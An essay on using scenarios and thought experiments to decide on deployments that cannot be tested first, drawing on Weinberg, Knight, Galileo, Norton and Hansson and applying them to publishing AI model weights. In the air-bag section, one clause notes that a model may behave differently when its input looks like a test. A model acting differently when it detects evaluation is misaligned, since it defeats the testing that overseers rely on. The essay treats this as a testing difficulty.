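# Scenario-based deliberation as evidence for deployment decisions that cannot be tested first

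## Decisions that must be made before anything can be tested

Scenario-based deliberation is a way of choosing between options by working through what each would lead to in several imagined courses of events. Governments, engineers and companies fall back on it for decisions about deploying a technology when no experiment could show them the consequences beforehand. Nuclear reactor licensing has long involved such decisions, and companies that build AI models face them too. Deploying a model means making it available to people inside or outside the company that built it.

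In the classic account of this problem, *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg asked what it would take to measure the genetic harm from a very small dose of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth as much, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. This mattered because radiation standards allowed part of the population roughly that dose each year. Confirming the increase by direct experiment would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent.

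The experiment needs so many mice because experimenters have to distinguish a very slight increase in rare events from chance variation. The number of mice required grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large takes about four times as many. Weinberg's figures fit this pattern. A dose some 30 times larger would still take about 10 million mice, which is 800 times fewer than 8 billion, and 30 squared is 900. Researchers would then still have to extrapolate from mice to people. A negative result would not prove the exposure entirely harmless either, since no finite experiment can.

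Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that scientists can state precisely but science cannot answer. In a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*, he observed that the law expected regulators to regulate even where science could hardly help them.

A correspondent of *Minerva*, the journal that had published the 1972 paper, found the idea useful but imprecise. The letter, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, distinguished questions that science inherently cannot answer from those it cannot answer yet, and objected that Weinberg's examples mixed the two. The distinction matters for deployment decisions because waiting helps only if the missing knowledge can eventually be obtained. The emergency cooling of reactors was one such case. Small-scale experiments at Idaho Falls had raised doubts about it, and Weinberg thought that more experiments and analysis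 could clearly settle the point, but he worried that political pressure would force a decision first.

### Why a test may be impossible

A full test of a deployment may be impossible for four reasons: the harm is irreversible, the event is too rare, the test would itself do the harm, or the real situation differs from any test in a way that matters. Several of these reasons can apply to the same decision.

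Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is irreversible. Anyone can download them, and the company cannot recall the copies if someone discovers a dangerous use a month later. The release will produce evidence about the model's effects, but too late to inform the decision to release it.

The standard example of an event too rare to test for is a catastrophic reactor accident. Weinberg cited an estimated probability of about one in ten million per reactor per year, and remarked that checking it directly would mean building, say, 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even then, the result could barely distinguish the estimate from one twice as high. If the estimate were exactly right, we would expect one accident in those ten million reactor-years, but there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

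Then there are tests that would do the harm themselves. To learn for certain whether an AI model enables novices to make and spread a dangerous pathogen, researchers would have to let novices make one and spread it. No one proposes this. (A test can also do damage that its designers never planned.)

Real conditions can differ from test conditions, as they did with air bags. Before air bags came into mass use around 1990, safety engineers ran crash tests with dummies representing many body weights and builds, including those of infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design accordingly. Inflating air bags still injured a considerable number of people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), and engineers substantially reduced the injuries only by studying real accidents. Testing AI models is further complicated because a model may respond differently when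 its input looks like a test.

The air bag story ended tolerably well because most of the injuries were minor and engineers could change the next design. When a test doesn't match reality and the resulting harm is irreversible, engineers have no such second chance. Very large structures are nearly in this category. A manufacturer can build a full-scale prototype of a jet engine and fix its faults, but nobody builds a trial Aswan Dam. Such a dam has a service life of perhaps a century, so it would make little sense to wait and see how a trial version held up.

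### What remains testable

Nobody can test the whole course of events from deployment to harm, but many of the individual steps can be tested in ordinary ways, so saying that no experiment is possible is usually an overstatement.

Reactor engineers estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident with accident trees, in which each branch starts from the failure of a particular component. They calculate it from the components' failure rates, on which Weinberg noted they often have good statistics because they have tested ion chambers, transistors and control rod bearings of the same type. Weinberg distrusted the result, partly because it was so small and partly because nobody could prove that the trees included every way of failing. Multiplying failure rates can also mislead when failures share a cause. Three safety valves that each fail with a probability of one in a thousand seem to have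 one chance in a billion of failing together. But if all three are in the same factory hall, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one fire or one maintenance mistake can disable all of them.

So good data on the parts do not add up to good data on the whole, but they do settle some questions, as Weinberg's example of a boiling water reactor shows. Experts agreed that if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the reactor had additional counter-measures. Weinberg classed this as plain science. But the experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at the same moment, with some calling the event incredible and others refusing to. We can know what would follow from an event without knowing whether it will ever happen. In the case of AI misuse, researchers can likewise measure how much a model helps people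 with single laboratory steps on harmless materials, but they cannot measure whether somebody will one day carry out all the steps with a real pathogen.

Engineers can also make the untestable part matter less. Weinberg reports that the controversy over permitted reactor emissions ended when builders learned to keep emissions at or below a hundredth of the original standard. Nobody had run the experiment on 8 billion mice, but the dose was now so close to zero that the unanswered question lost most of its importance.

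### Known and unknown probabilities

When a decision cannot be tested first, reliable probabilities are usually unavailable too. Economists describe this situation using terms from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that no such group exists. An insurer can count fires over thousands of similar houses, but a company about to release the first model with some new ability has no earlier releases of that kind to count.

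Knight also found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single case as absolutely isolated where objective probabilities enter the calculation, except a decision that stakes the person's whole fortune or life. This exception bears on irreversible deployments. In ordinary business, a gain in one venture may make up for a loss in another, but someone who has lost everything has no other venture through which to recover.

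According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, such as dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Strictly, then, almost every real decision is a decision under uncertainty, and treating it as a decision under risk simplifies it. That simplification may be reasonable for a component with a long, well-documented record of use, but it is much less safe when the probabilities are experts' guesses about a new type of component. The term "risk" can be confusing here because in everyday language, and in most writing about AI safety, it means a possible harm, whether or not anyone knows its probability.

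Deep uncertainty is a state in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the outcomes are. This definition closely follows the wording of Robert Lempert, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND. The parties may also lack an agreed account of how the system works, so that they could not say which quantities to estimate. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* extends the term to disagreement over how to weigh and value the outcomes. There is a case for the narrower usage, since two people can agree completely about what a release would cause and still disagree about whether it is worth it.

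### From an imagined event to a recommendation

Here, a scenario is a description of events that could follow from a choice, including their causes and steps. For example, a usable scenario in which a cyberattack follows a model's release must specify who gets the model, what they could not have done without it, which defences they meet and why those defences fail. Stating only that the model is released and an attack follows is not enough.

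A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test or support a claim without carrying the case out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual procedure as picturing a situation, letting it run or performing some operation on it, seeing what happens, and drawing a conclusion. One of its examples comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. He concluded that space is infinite in either case. The argument fails because he overlooked the possibility that space is finite but has no edge, just as a circle has no edge for anything moving along it. An accident tree can similarly leave out a way of failing.

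In a tabletop exercise, participants take assigned roles and respond to events as a facilitator reveals them, without touching any live system. They might play the head of security, the lawyer and the press officer of a company whose model has leaked. The exercise can reveal how people might decide and where their plans conflict. The scenario's author decides how the thieves and the model behave, unless other participants play those parts.

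Anyone who bases a recommendation on imagined events must first make a credible claim about the consequences of those events, then use those consequences to rank the options.

Suppose a company is choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering the model only through its own servers, and someone writes a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model to break into hospital networks. Working out the consequences means answering factual questions: whether the gang could have managed with other tools, whether the hospitals would have patched their software in time, and whether the company would have noticed the gang and cut it off if the model ran only on its servers. Even if everyone accepts the answers, the company still has to weigh the harm to patients against what researchers and small firms would gain from having the weights, and more detail about the gang won't settle that.

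Weinberg sorted the dispute over supersonic airliners in a similar way. He took the link between increased sunlight and skin cancer as established. The effect of engine exhaust on stratospheric ozone had less direct evidence and was partly trans-scientific. In his view, whether to go ahead with the aircraft on the available evidence was mainly a question of values, and where people lack consensus on values, the decision has to be political. He did not think the division was clean. Ends have repercussions that need technical study, and technical means have repercussions that need moral judgement, so a real discussion will go back and forth between the two steps. It still helps to ask which step a given objection applies to.

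Weinberg's comparison of American and Soviet reactors illustrates this distinction. Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors had no containment shells, which are meant to hold in radioactive material after a catastrophic accident. Soviet engineers argued that their primary systems were too rugged for such an accident to be credible, and that the shell would fail anyway if an accident were severe enough. Both are claims about what would happen. Weinberg also saw a disagreement about how safe is safe enough, which concerns the ranking.

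Weinberg thought that the openness of the American debate had a drawback. Once people discussed an unlikely failure publicly, it seemed more plausible than the scientists who had cautiously formulated it ever intended, and American designers added one safety system after another. He still thought the added emphasis on safety was, on balance, an advantage. The newer Soviet reactors did have containment shells, though he could not tell how much the American debate had influenced the change.

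Rival views of scenario-based deliberation differ on two questions. The first is whether an imagined course of events can support any claim about consequences and, if so, how strong a claim. The second is how to get from agreed consequences to a ranking. Several of the views include objections on both points.

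## The view that imagined cases can yield knowledge

People sometimes learn about the world by thinking through a case that nobody has tried, and the clearest examples come from physics. The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined a chain lying over a frictionless wedge, with its ends level, and asked whether it would slide. He then imagined adding links until the ends joined in a loop beneath the wedge. If the chain slid at all, the loop would go round forever, because after each small movement it would lie exactly as before. Nothing runs forever unaided, so the loop stays still. The added part pulls equally on both ends, so the original chain would stay still without it.

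Nobody can run this experiment, since no real surface is frictionless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach believed that the thought experiment works because we have a store of "instinctive knowledge" from past experience, in this case that perpetual motion doesn't happen. If he is right, thinking about the chain lets us apply old observations to a case we had never considered, but doesn't supply new ones.

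### Galileo's tied stones

The thought experiment that philosophers have argued about most comes from Galileo's dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), in a passage reproduced by Fowler, in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. Aristotle, as Galileo reports him, held that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights, so that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, argues against him roughly as follows:

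1. Every falling body has a natural speed, and a heavier body has a greater one.
2. Suppose that a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at four.
3. Tie them together. The slow stone holds back the fast one, so the pair falls at less than eight.
4. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by step 1 it falls at more than eight. (If speed were strictly proportional to weight, it would fall at twelve.)
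5. The pair cannot do both, so step 1 is false.

Salviati concludes that large and small bodies of the same density fall at the same speed. Simplicio, who defends Aristotle, objects that adding the small stone adds weight and so should add speed. Salviati replies that a stone lying on top of another adds to its weight on a balance, but does not press on it while both are falling. He compares this to trying to strike a man with a lance when he is running away as fast as you are chasing him.

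The argument is persuasive but has a gap. Markus Schrenk (2004) points out in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies* that the contradiction shows only that at least one of the steps is wrong, and Aristotle's defenders need not give up the first. They can reply that if the tied stones are one body, it has no slower part to hold it back, so step 3 fails. If the stones are two bodies, no heavier body exists, so step 4 fails. Schrenk illustrates the problem with an argument that has the same form as Galileo's but convinces nobody. If big portions of ice cream are better than small ones, then adding a small portion to a big one must lower the average quality, yet must also improve it because the result is bigger, so all portions must be equally good.

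The philosopher Simon Blackburn tried to close the gap with a falling dumbbell whose connecting rod gets thinner until it snaps, turning one body into two. He finds it incredible that the final break should suddenly change the speed of the fall. Schrenk agrees, but thinks we know this from experience. If so, the argument depends on observation, which Salviati had promised to do without.

Galileo's conclusion that all bodies fall at the same speed also does not follow from his refutation of the claim that heavier bodies always fall faster. Lighter bodies might fall faster instead, or different bodies might follow different rules. Schrenk shows that repeating the argument with "slower" in place of "faster" rules out the first possibility, but ruling out the second requires the further assumption that nature fixes the speed of all bodies in the same way.

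Galileo's tied-stones argument refutes, at most, the idea that weight alone fixes how fast a body falls. He admits that when a hundred-pound iron ball and a one-pound ball are dropped together from a hundred cubits, the small ball is still two finger-breadths from the ground when the large one lands. (Aristotle's rule would put it ninety-nine cubits short.) The small ball lags because air resistance is greater in proportion to its weight. So in air a heavier ball does fall slightly faster than a lighter one of the same material, without contradiction, because speed also depends on size and shape.

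### Thought experiments as arguments

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton holds that every thought experiment is an argument presented as a picture or a story. In his view, pure thought cannot produce knowledge of nature and can only transform what we already know. Deductive and inductive arguments are the only transformations he knows of that preserve truth, or probably preserve it. Everything we learn about the world from a thought experiment must therefore come from its premises, some of which may be so familiar that nobody states them.

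Norton's view that thought experiments are arguments involves two claims. The first is that we can always rewrite a thought experiment as an argument, and should believe its result only as far as that argument supports it. Norton has done this for many examples from physics and invites critics to produce one that cannot be rewritten. The second is that a person carrying out a thought experiment is in fact carrying out an argument. This second claim is partly about psychology, and Norton concedes that a cautious reader could accept the first without it.

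He does not think picturing a case adds any support. To show this, he imagines an electric motor driving a generator whose current runs back to the motor, with a shiny brass wattmeter showing surplus power. The picture is as clear as that of Stevin's chain, but the machine would violate the conservation of energy. We trust the picture of the chain and not that of the motor because of what we already know about energy.

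Norton then asks how anyone could use thought experiments reliably. We might trust an oracle without understanding it if its predictions had nearly always come true, but thought experiments have no such record. Supporters of almost every scientific theory, including very bad ones, have found some in their favour. The sign of a good thought experiment must therefore lie within the thought experiment itself. It must be a structure that successful ones share, because we can freely change details such as whether Einstein's elevator is made of wood or steel. Norton calls any system of such structures a logic, and concludes that thought experiments are reliable only if some logic governs them. He uses "logic" broadly, to include inductive and informal reasoning.

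He tests this account on pairs in which a thought experiment supports a result and an "anti thought experiment" supports its opposite. A satisfactory theory has to explain what went wrong inside the one that failed. One pair concerns a helicopter rotor that pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, producing a lift of *mv*. If engineers design rotors of every size so that air speed is proportional to rotation speed, a rotor with twice the radius and half the rotation speed sweeps four times the area but moves the air half as fast. It therefore pushes down 2*m* of air each second at *v*/2, so the lift is still *mv*.

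Each further doubling has the same effect. After ten doublings, the rotor is 1,024 times as wide and turns 1,024 times more slowly, producing the same lift with 1/1,024 of the power. If we imagine doubling it forever, we arrive at an infinitely large rotor that holds up the helicopter without turning. The anti thought experiment starts with a rotor at rest, which produces no lift. Doubling its size doesn't change that, so an infinitely large rotor at rest produces no lift either.

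According to Norton, the first version goes wrong only at the end. Every finite rotor in the series works as described, but lift requires a current of air, and in the limit there is none. The mistake is to assume that an endless series of possible machines must end in a possible machine. Picturing the rotors more clearly would not reveal this mistake, because the pictures of the finite rotors are all accurate.

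### What imagining might add to argument

James Robert Brown, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on thought experiments, thinks that a few thought experiments give us more than argument can. In his account, laws of nature are relations between abstract entities, and the mind can sometimes grasp them directly. His main example is Galileo's case. Once the contradiction has ruled out Aristotle's view, he thinks, we simply see that all bodies fall at the same speed. Brown regards this knowledge as fallible, but he holds that we gain it without new data and that it is neither derived from old data nor a truth of logic.

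Norton objects that nobody knows how this grasp of laws works or when it fails. Brown replies that people trusted their eyes long before anyone understood vision. But people also quickly learned when their eyes were unreliable, for example in weak light, and Norton sees nothing comparable for insight into laws. The encyclopedia entry suggests that drunkenness and inattention would impair this insight, but they also impair ordinary reasoning, so they do not help us decide between two sober people with opposite insights. Schrenk's point about the missing assumption also weakens Brown's best example, because someone who seems to see a law may be using a premise without noticing it.

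Tamar Gendler, in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), argues that reasoning about particular things in an imaginary situation can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. Her account does not need a realm of abstract laws. An Aristotelian faced with the tied stones has several logically permissible ways to avoid Galileo's conclusion. But readers who ask what they would expect to see if they were there draw on experience they had never put into words, and they reorganise their beliefs around the answer. Norton replies that ordinary arguments can also force people to revise their concepts, as Bertrand Russell's paradox did in set theory. He adds that if something other than argument turns the tacit experience into a conclusion, we need a reason to trust it.

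Even if Norton is right about justification, Gendler's account fits something that often happens in planning. Staff at an AI company may believe that they can withdraw a model within an hour, and know that the only engineer with the necessary permissions is on leave in August. Nobody connects the two until someone asks them to imagine a leak on 10 August. They could have deduced the problem from what they already knew, but they did so only because they imagined a specific date.

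Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, gives a third account, in which people reason by building a mental model of the situation and running it. The written story works like instructions for building the model, which is not itself made of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this approach one of the most promising, but notes that supporters still have to explain how a model that contains no statements can change what people believe.

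Norton answers with the example of a table setting. If the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to the right, anyone can picture the arrangement and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. The conclusion is reliable because spatial order really works this way. For Norton, the mental model is therefore a template with three slots, which makes it a kind of logic. The same template fails for many other relations. If Anna trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carla, we can just as easily picture the three in a row, but it doesn't follow that Anna trusts Carla. So even if Nersessian is right about how people reason, we still need to know whether the model they use fits the subject.

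Michael Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, argues that this dependence on the subject is a problem for Norton himself. In Norton's theory of induction, the strength of an inductive inference depends only on facts about its subject, not on its form. If one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C, we may infer that other pure samples will too, but we may infer nothing about other wax from one sample that melts at 91 °C. The two inferences have the same form, but pure samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point and samples of wax do not. If this theory is correct, the structure of a thought experiment that relies on induction cannot show whether it is reliable, but Norton's argument view requires that it can.

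Stuart proposes keeping the original view for deductive thought experiments. For inductive ones, he would rewrite the inductive step as an argument to find the facts it depends on, and judge the conclusion by those facts. He admits that this makes the view less distinctive, since even Brown agrees that facts justify conclusions. He also raises the worry that Norton's view is trivial, because Norton counts something as an argument if it could be evaluated with some present or future logic.

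Stuart's version is the most useful for deployment decisions. In Einstein's example, generalizing from one closed elevator to all of physics requires assuming that the case is typical. A scenario about one criminal gang needs a similar assumption to support a claim about gangs in general, and we can't find out whether that assumption is true just by reading the scenario carefully.

### From falling stones to practical choices

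The American philosopher John Dewey thought imagination was central to everyday decisions. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" of competing lines of action. It begins when a person's habits and impulses conflict and they cannot carry on as before. They then imagine taking each course, see where it leads and notice how they respond. Dewey thought this valuable because an imagined act can be taken back, unlike a real one. He also argued that we are moved by our present response to the imagined result rather than by a sum of future pleasures and pains.

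Dewey explains why people rehearse, but a rehearsal can be wrong about what would happen. In *Imagining Under Constraints* (2016), Amy Kind argues that imagining can justify beliefs about the actual world if the person constrains it in two ways. The imagined situation must match the world as it is, except where the person deliberately changes something, and the person must then follow through the consequences of that change. One of Kind's examples is Temple Grandin, a designer of livestock facilities who reports running her equipment in her mind before anyone builds it. Grandin bases the imagined cattle's behavior on what she knows about how cattle move and what frightens them.

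Kind's conditions are easier to meet for falling stones than for the social consequences of a technology. Galileo needed only a few facts about stones, and these are the same everywhere and every year. Facts about how criminals choose their targets or how quickly hospitals update their software vary between countries and soon go out of date. The details of a physical case also matter less. Norton remarks that Galileo could have used a brick and a pebble, or a cannon ball and a musket ball, with the same result. In a scenario about an attack on a hospital, the outcome may depend heavily on whether the attack comes on a weekday morning or during a holiday weekend, and the scenario's author may not know which details matter.

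Working out the consequences is harder too. We can imagine tying two stones together while the rest of the world stays the same, but releasing a model changes what many people do, and they respond to each other. Criminals look for new uses, security companies build new defences, and a published warning may lead the hospitals to fix the weakness it describes. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes made a related complaint about stories in which people split in two like amoebas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought they leave out the background conditions we need to reach a conclusion. The encyclopedia recommends adding the relevant detail in response. This is good advice, but each added detail also makes the story as a whole less likely to come true.

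Finally, people can often check a physical thought experiment. In Galileo's dialogue, Sagredo says he has dropped a cannon ball and a musket ball from 200 cubits and seen the heavier one land less than a span ahead. Nobody can check an irreversible release this way before deciding whether to go ahead.

Some parts of a social scenario do meet Kind's conditions. A company's staff know its procedures and can work out quite reliably who would have to approve an emergency shutdown. They are much less reliable when they imagine what strangers will do with a new tool over several years.

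### A release scenario as numbered premises

Norton's method of rewriting thought experiments also works for scenarios. Take the company that is choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering the model only through its own servers, and that fears an attack on hospitals. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. If the company publishes the weights, criminal gangs will obtain the model, and nobody will be able to take it back. (Empirical)
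2. The model would enable gangs without expert programmers to break into hospital networks that they could not otherwise enter. (Empirical)
3. Many hospitals take months to repair known weaknesses in their software. (Empirical)
4. So if the company publishes the weights, a gang will probably use the model to shut down a hospital network. (Inferential, from 1, 2 and 3)
5. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company will detect and block most attempts of this kind. (Empirical)
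6. So keeping the model on the servers makes such an attack much less likely. (Inferential, from 4 and 5)
7. Keeping it there also prevents researchers and small firms from doing some useful work. (Empirical)
8. The company ought to accept the loss of that work in order to make such an attack that much less likely. (Evaluative)

The recommendation is that the company should not publish the weights.

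Writing the scenario out shows where each part came from. Imagining helped with the inferential steps by connecting the gang, the model and the slow repairs in a single course of events. The empirical premises still need evidence, such as experiments on what novices can do with the model and records of how long hospitals take to install updates. Beyond its three stated premises, step 4 also assumes that some gang will want to attack a hospital and will persist until it succeeds. A critic might add an opposite scenario in which hospital staff use the published weights to find the weaknesses first. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed tests for such opposed possibilities.

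But even if everyone accepts the first seven premises, the recommendation does not follow without the eighth. Someone could replace that premise with the claim that the useful work is worth the additional danger, and consistently conclude that the company should publish.

More precise forecasts would not remove the need for an evaluative premise. If the company learned that publishing would lead to ten deaths from attacks and prevent twelve through better medical research, it would still have to decide whether to choose the option with fewer deaths, or whether deaths that it helps criminals to cause count for more than deaths that it fails to prevent. Sometimes the premise is so uncontroversial that nobody mentions it. If one option were better for everyone in every respect, hardly anyone would ask why the company should choose it, but the recommendation would still depend on the premise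 that the company should choose what is better for everyone.

One objection is that imagined cases can support value judgements too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Judith Thomson's violinist. You wake up to find that music lovers have connected you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Most readers judge that you may disconnect yourself, and Thomson uses this to distinguish a right to life from a right to whatever one needs to live. So imagining a case can help people discover what they value. But the story only describes the situation. The reader supplies the judgement that you may leave, and another reader could disagree without misunderstanding the story.

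Dewey might object to this separation, because in a dramatic rehearsal we respond to the outcome as we imagine it. An employee who pictures the hospital may immediately feel that the company must not publish the weights. That response deserves attention, but it depends partly on which events the scenario's author chose to describe and how vividly, and imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. It is also the response of someone at the company, while the patients and the researchers would bear the consequences. To treat it as a reason for keeping the weights private, the company needs the evaluative premise that the response takes proper account of all these people.

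## The view that scenarios show only what is possible

The company's argument about hospitals relied on the claim that a gang would *probably* misuse the published weights. If the company lacks good evidence for its premises, it can say only that a gang might. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), Hansson examines what people can conclude from weaker claims like this. He uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws its conclusion only from the fact that an action may have certain consequences.

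Hansson's subject was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics warned of mind control and self-replicating machines, while enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and cures for major diseases. Nobody knew whether anyone could build these devices. Hansson remarks that each side was fully aware of the uncertainty in its opponents' predictions but tended to play it down in its own.

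Mere possibility arguments have a negative and a positive form. In the negative form, an action can lead to an outcome that should not happen, so nobody should take that action. For example, nanotechnology could provide new means of mind control, so we should not develop it. In the positive form, an action can lead to an outcome that should happen, so someone should take it. Nanotechnology could provide devices that clear blocked arteries, so we should develop it.

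Sometimes an argument like this is good enough to act on. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously listen, since he would give up only a joke. A similar argument for stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because they might have toxic effects that appear only after years of use, is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

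People can sometimes go beyond saying that a harm is possible and estimate how likely it is. In another of Hansson's examples, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him replies that the newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. His friend answers that the dangers of these foods are quite uncertain, whereas about half of smokers die early because they smoke. Such statistics are often unavailable for a technology that does not exist yet.

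A serious problem with arguments that appeal only to possibility is that we can invent as many as we like. Almost anything we do might start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so might doing nothing. Hansson thinks we should generally ignore such possibilities unless we have a reason to find them more credible for one option than for another. He also warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, or only those that support what we already believed. He adds in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) that a biased selection is especially likely when only one side has a rich or passionate group campaigning for it.

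### The tests of alternative effects and alternative causes

Hansson proposes two tests for mere possibility arguments. The test of alternative effects asks whether the same action could just as well have an opposite effect. Against a negative argument, it works like this:

1. A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so nobody should do A.
2. But if someone does A, a different outcome B′ is not less plausible than B.
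3. Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
4. So the argument against A fails.

Hansson states the conclusion more strongly, as a recommendation to do A, but adds in a note that if B and B′ are equally urgent, the counterargument only cancels the original argument. When the original argument is positive, B′ is a bad outcome, and preventing it is at least as urgent as bringing about B.

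One of Hansson's examples is the fear that nanotechnology will lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour. The same technology might produce implants that let disabled people move and feel their limbs again. Another is the fear that armies will attack with flying robots the size of insects. Armies could also use the robots to gather intelligence, and war might be less likely if each side knew what the other was doing. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter could answer that the robots would make it much harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't try to settle this dispute. He values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

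The test of alternative causes is whether B depends on A at all. A negative argument fails if B, or something equally bad, is at least as plausible without A as B is with it. For example, critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without. But similar divides already exist in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any useful new technology, including whatever we fund instead of nanotechnology, will probably create another.

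A positive argument can fail in the same way. Some people supported nanotechnology because it could remove salt from seawater cheaply. But biotechnology might do so first, and until somebody can outline how a solution would work, this is an argument for research in general.

The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger could not do the visitor any good as urgent as staying alive, and a loaded pistol would not kill him if he put it down.

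### Whether "not less plausible" means "not less probable"

Both tests require us to judge that one outcome is "not less plausible" than another, which seems to require comparing probabilities that people are supposed to lack in these situations. Hansson responds in a note that the condition holds if B′ is at least as plausible as B or if nobody can distinguish them in plausibility, so we do not need to grade the outcomes. The condition is meant to prevent people from relying on bare possibilities when there is evidence about how likely things are. If trials had shown that the drug-carrying devices often cure patients and very rarely harm them, a critic could not ignore the trials and say that harm is still possible.

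His reply works when we use the tests to cancel an argument, but it is less convincing when we use them to recommend an action. Suppose an action might kill 1,000 people or save 1,001, every life counts equally, and nobody can say which outcome is more plausible. Under Hansson's form, we should go ahead, because saving 1,001 people is slightly more urgent. Someone who gave the two outcomes equal probabilities would make the same decision. But if we cannot compare how plausible the outcomes are, it is hard to see why one additional life should settle the matter. It seems safer to use the tests only to reject arguments.

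The philosopher Gregor Betz also thinks such symmetry arguments have a limited role. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), he calls them weak and preliminary, because they consider only some of the possible effects of each option and a fuller analysis will make them obsolete. He suggests treating them as rules of thumb for building better arguments piece by piece.

Even a rough comparison may be harder than it looks. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, points out that when we use a scenario, we judge what is plausible in an imagined world, though it is only more or less plausible that our world will become that one. He calls this "plausibility squared".

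Estimated probabilities can also be badly wrong. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, recalls an influential American report of 1975 that predicted one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten, or one per 1,500. The actual rate was about 13 times the predicted one, though the comparison is rough because the reactors differ in design and operation.

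### The five-step procedure

By 2011, Hansson had made the two tests part of a longer procedure for assessing mere possibility arguments:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make these arguments more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the tests of alternative effects and alternative causes.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are.
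5. Look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect, a step that Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection.

The scientific step can rule out a scenario, as the 1969 scare over "polywater" shows. Polywater was supposedly a form of water that would grow at the expense of ordinary water until it had replaced all the water on Earth and killed all life. Some people proposed precautions, but, as Hansson explains, the claim was chemically very implausible, and scientists soon showed that polywater does not exist.

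Science can also give us enough reason to dismiss a possibility without strictly disproving it. No study can prove that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine will never contribute to autism in any child. But researchers have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. Hansson adds that riding a merry-go-round or eating ice cream with strawberries might cause autism in the same weak sense, and that the vaccine might equally protect against it. The tests of alternative causes and alternative effects therefore lead to the same conclusion as the studies.

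For the fourth step, Hansson uses three marks that make a possible event more worrying. The first is novelty, meaning we know little about the event from past experience. The second is a lack of limits in space and time, meaning its effects could spread everywhere or last indefinitely. The third is interference with a complex system in balance, such as an ecosystem, where a small change can have large and distant effects. Polywater would have had all three marks. They show how much could be at stake if a possibility is real, but they do not make it more credible, so it matters that the scientific step comes first.

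People may also need to repeat the procedure as they learn more. In July 1974, biologists voluntarily postponed some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After intensive study, they agreed in February 1975 that the dangers were manageable, and resumed work with safeguards. Hansson complains that, 44 years later, activists and many ethicists still described the effects of genetic modification as largely unknown. The postponement was easy to reverse, but not every precaution is. In the early 1980s, many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries kept it.

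### Applying the tests to the release of a model's weights

One argument is that a company should not publish a model's weights for anyone to download, because doing so could enable a gang to shut down a hospital network, and that should not happen.

Under the test of alternative effects, an opponent replies with the opposite scenario, in which hospital staff use the weights to repair their network first. If nobody knows who would be faster, we cannot say that the attack is more plausible than the defence. The two scenarios are also about equally urgent because they concern the same patients, so the opposite scenario cancels the argument.

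A supporter of the original argument can answer by showing that hospitals make repairs too slowly, which makes a successful defence less plausible than an attack. The supporter can also test the opponent's reply, which is itself a positive mere possibility argument that the company should publish because publishing could protect hospitals. This reply fails the test of alternative causes if hospital staff could get the same help from the model on the company's servers. Either answer restores the original argument if the supporter's factual claims are true.

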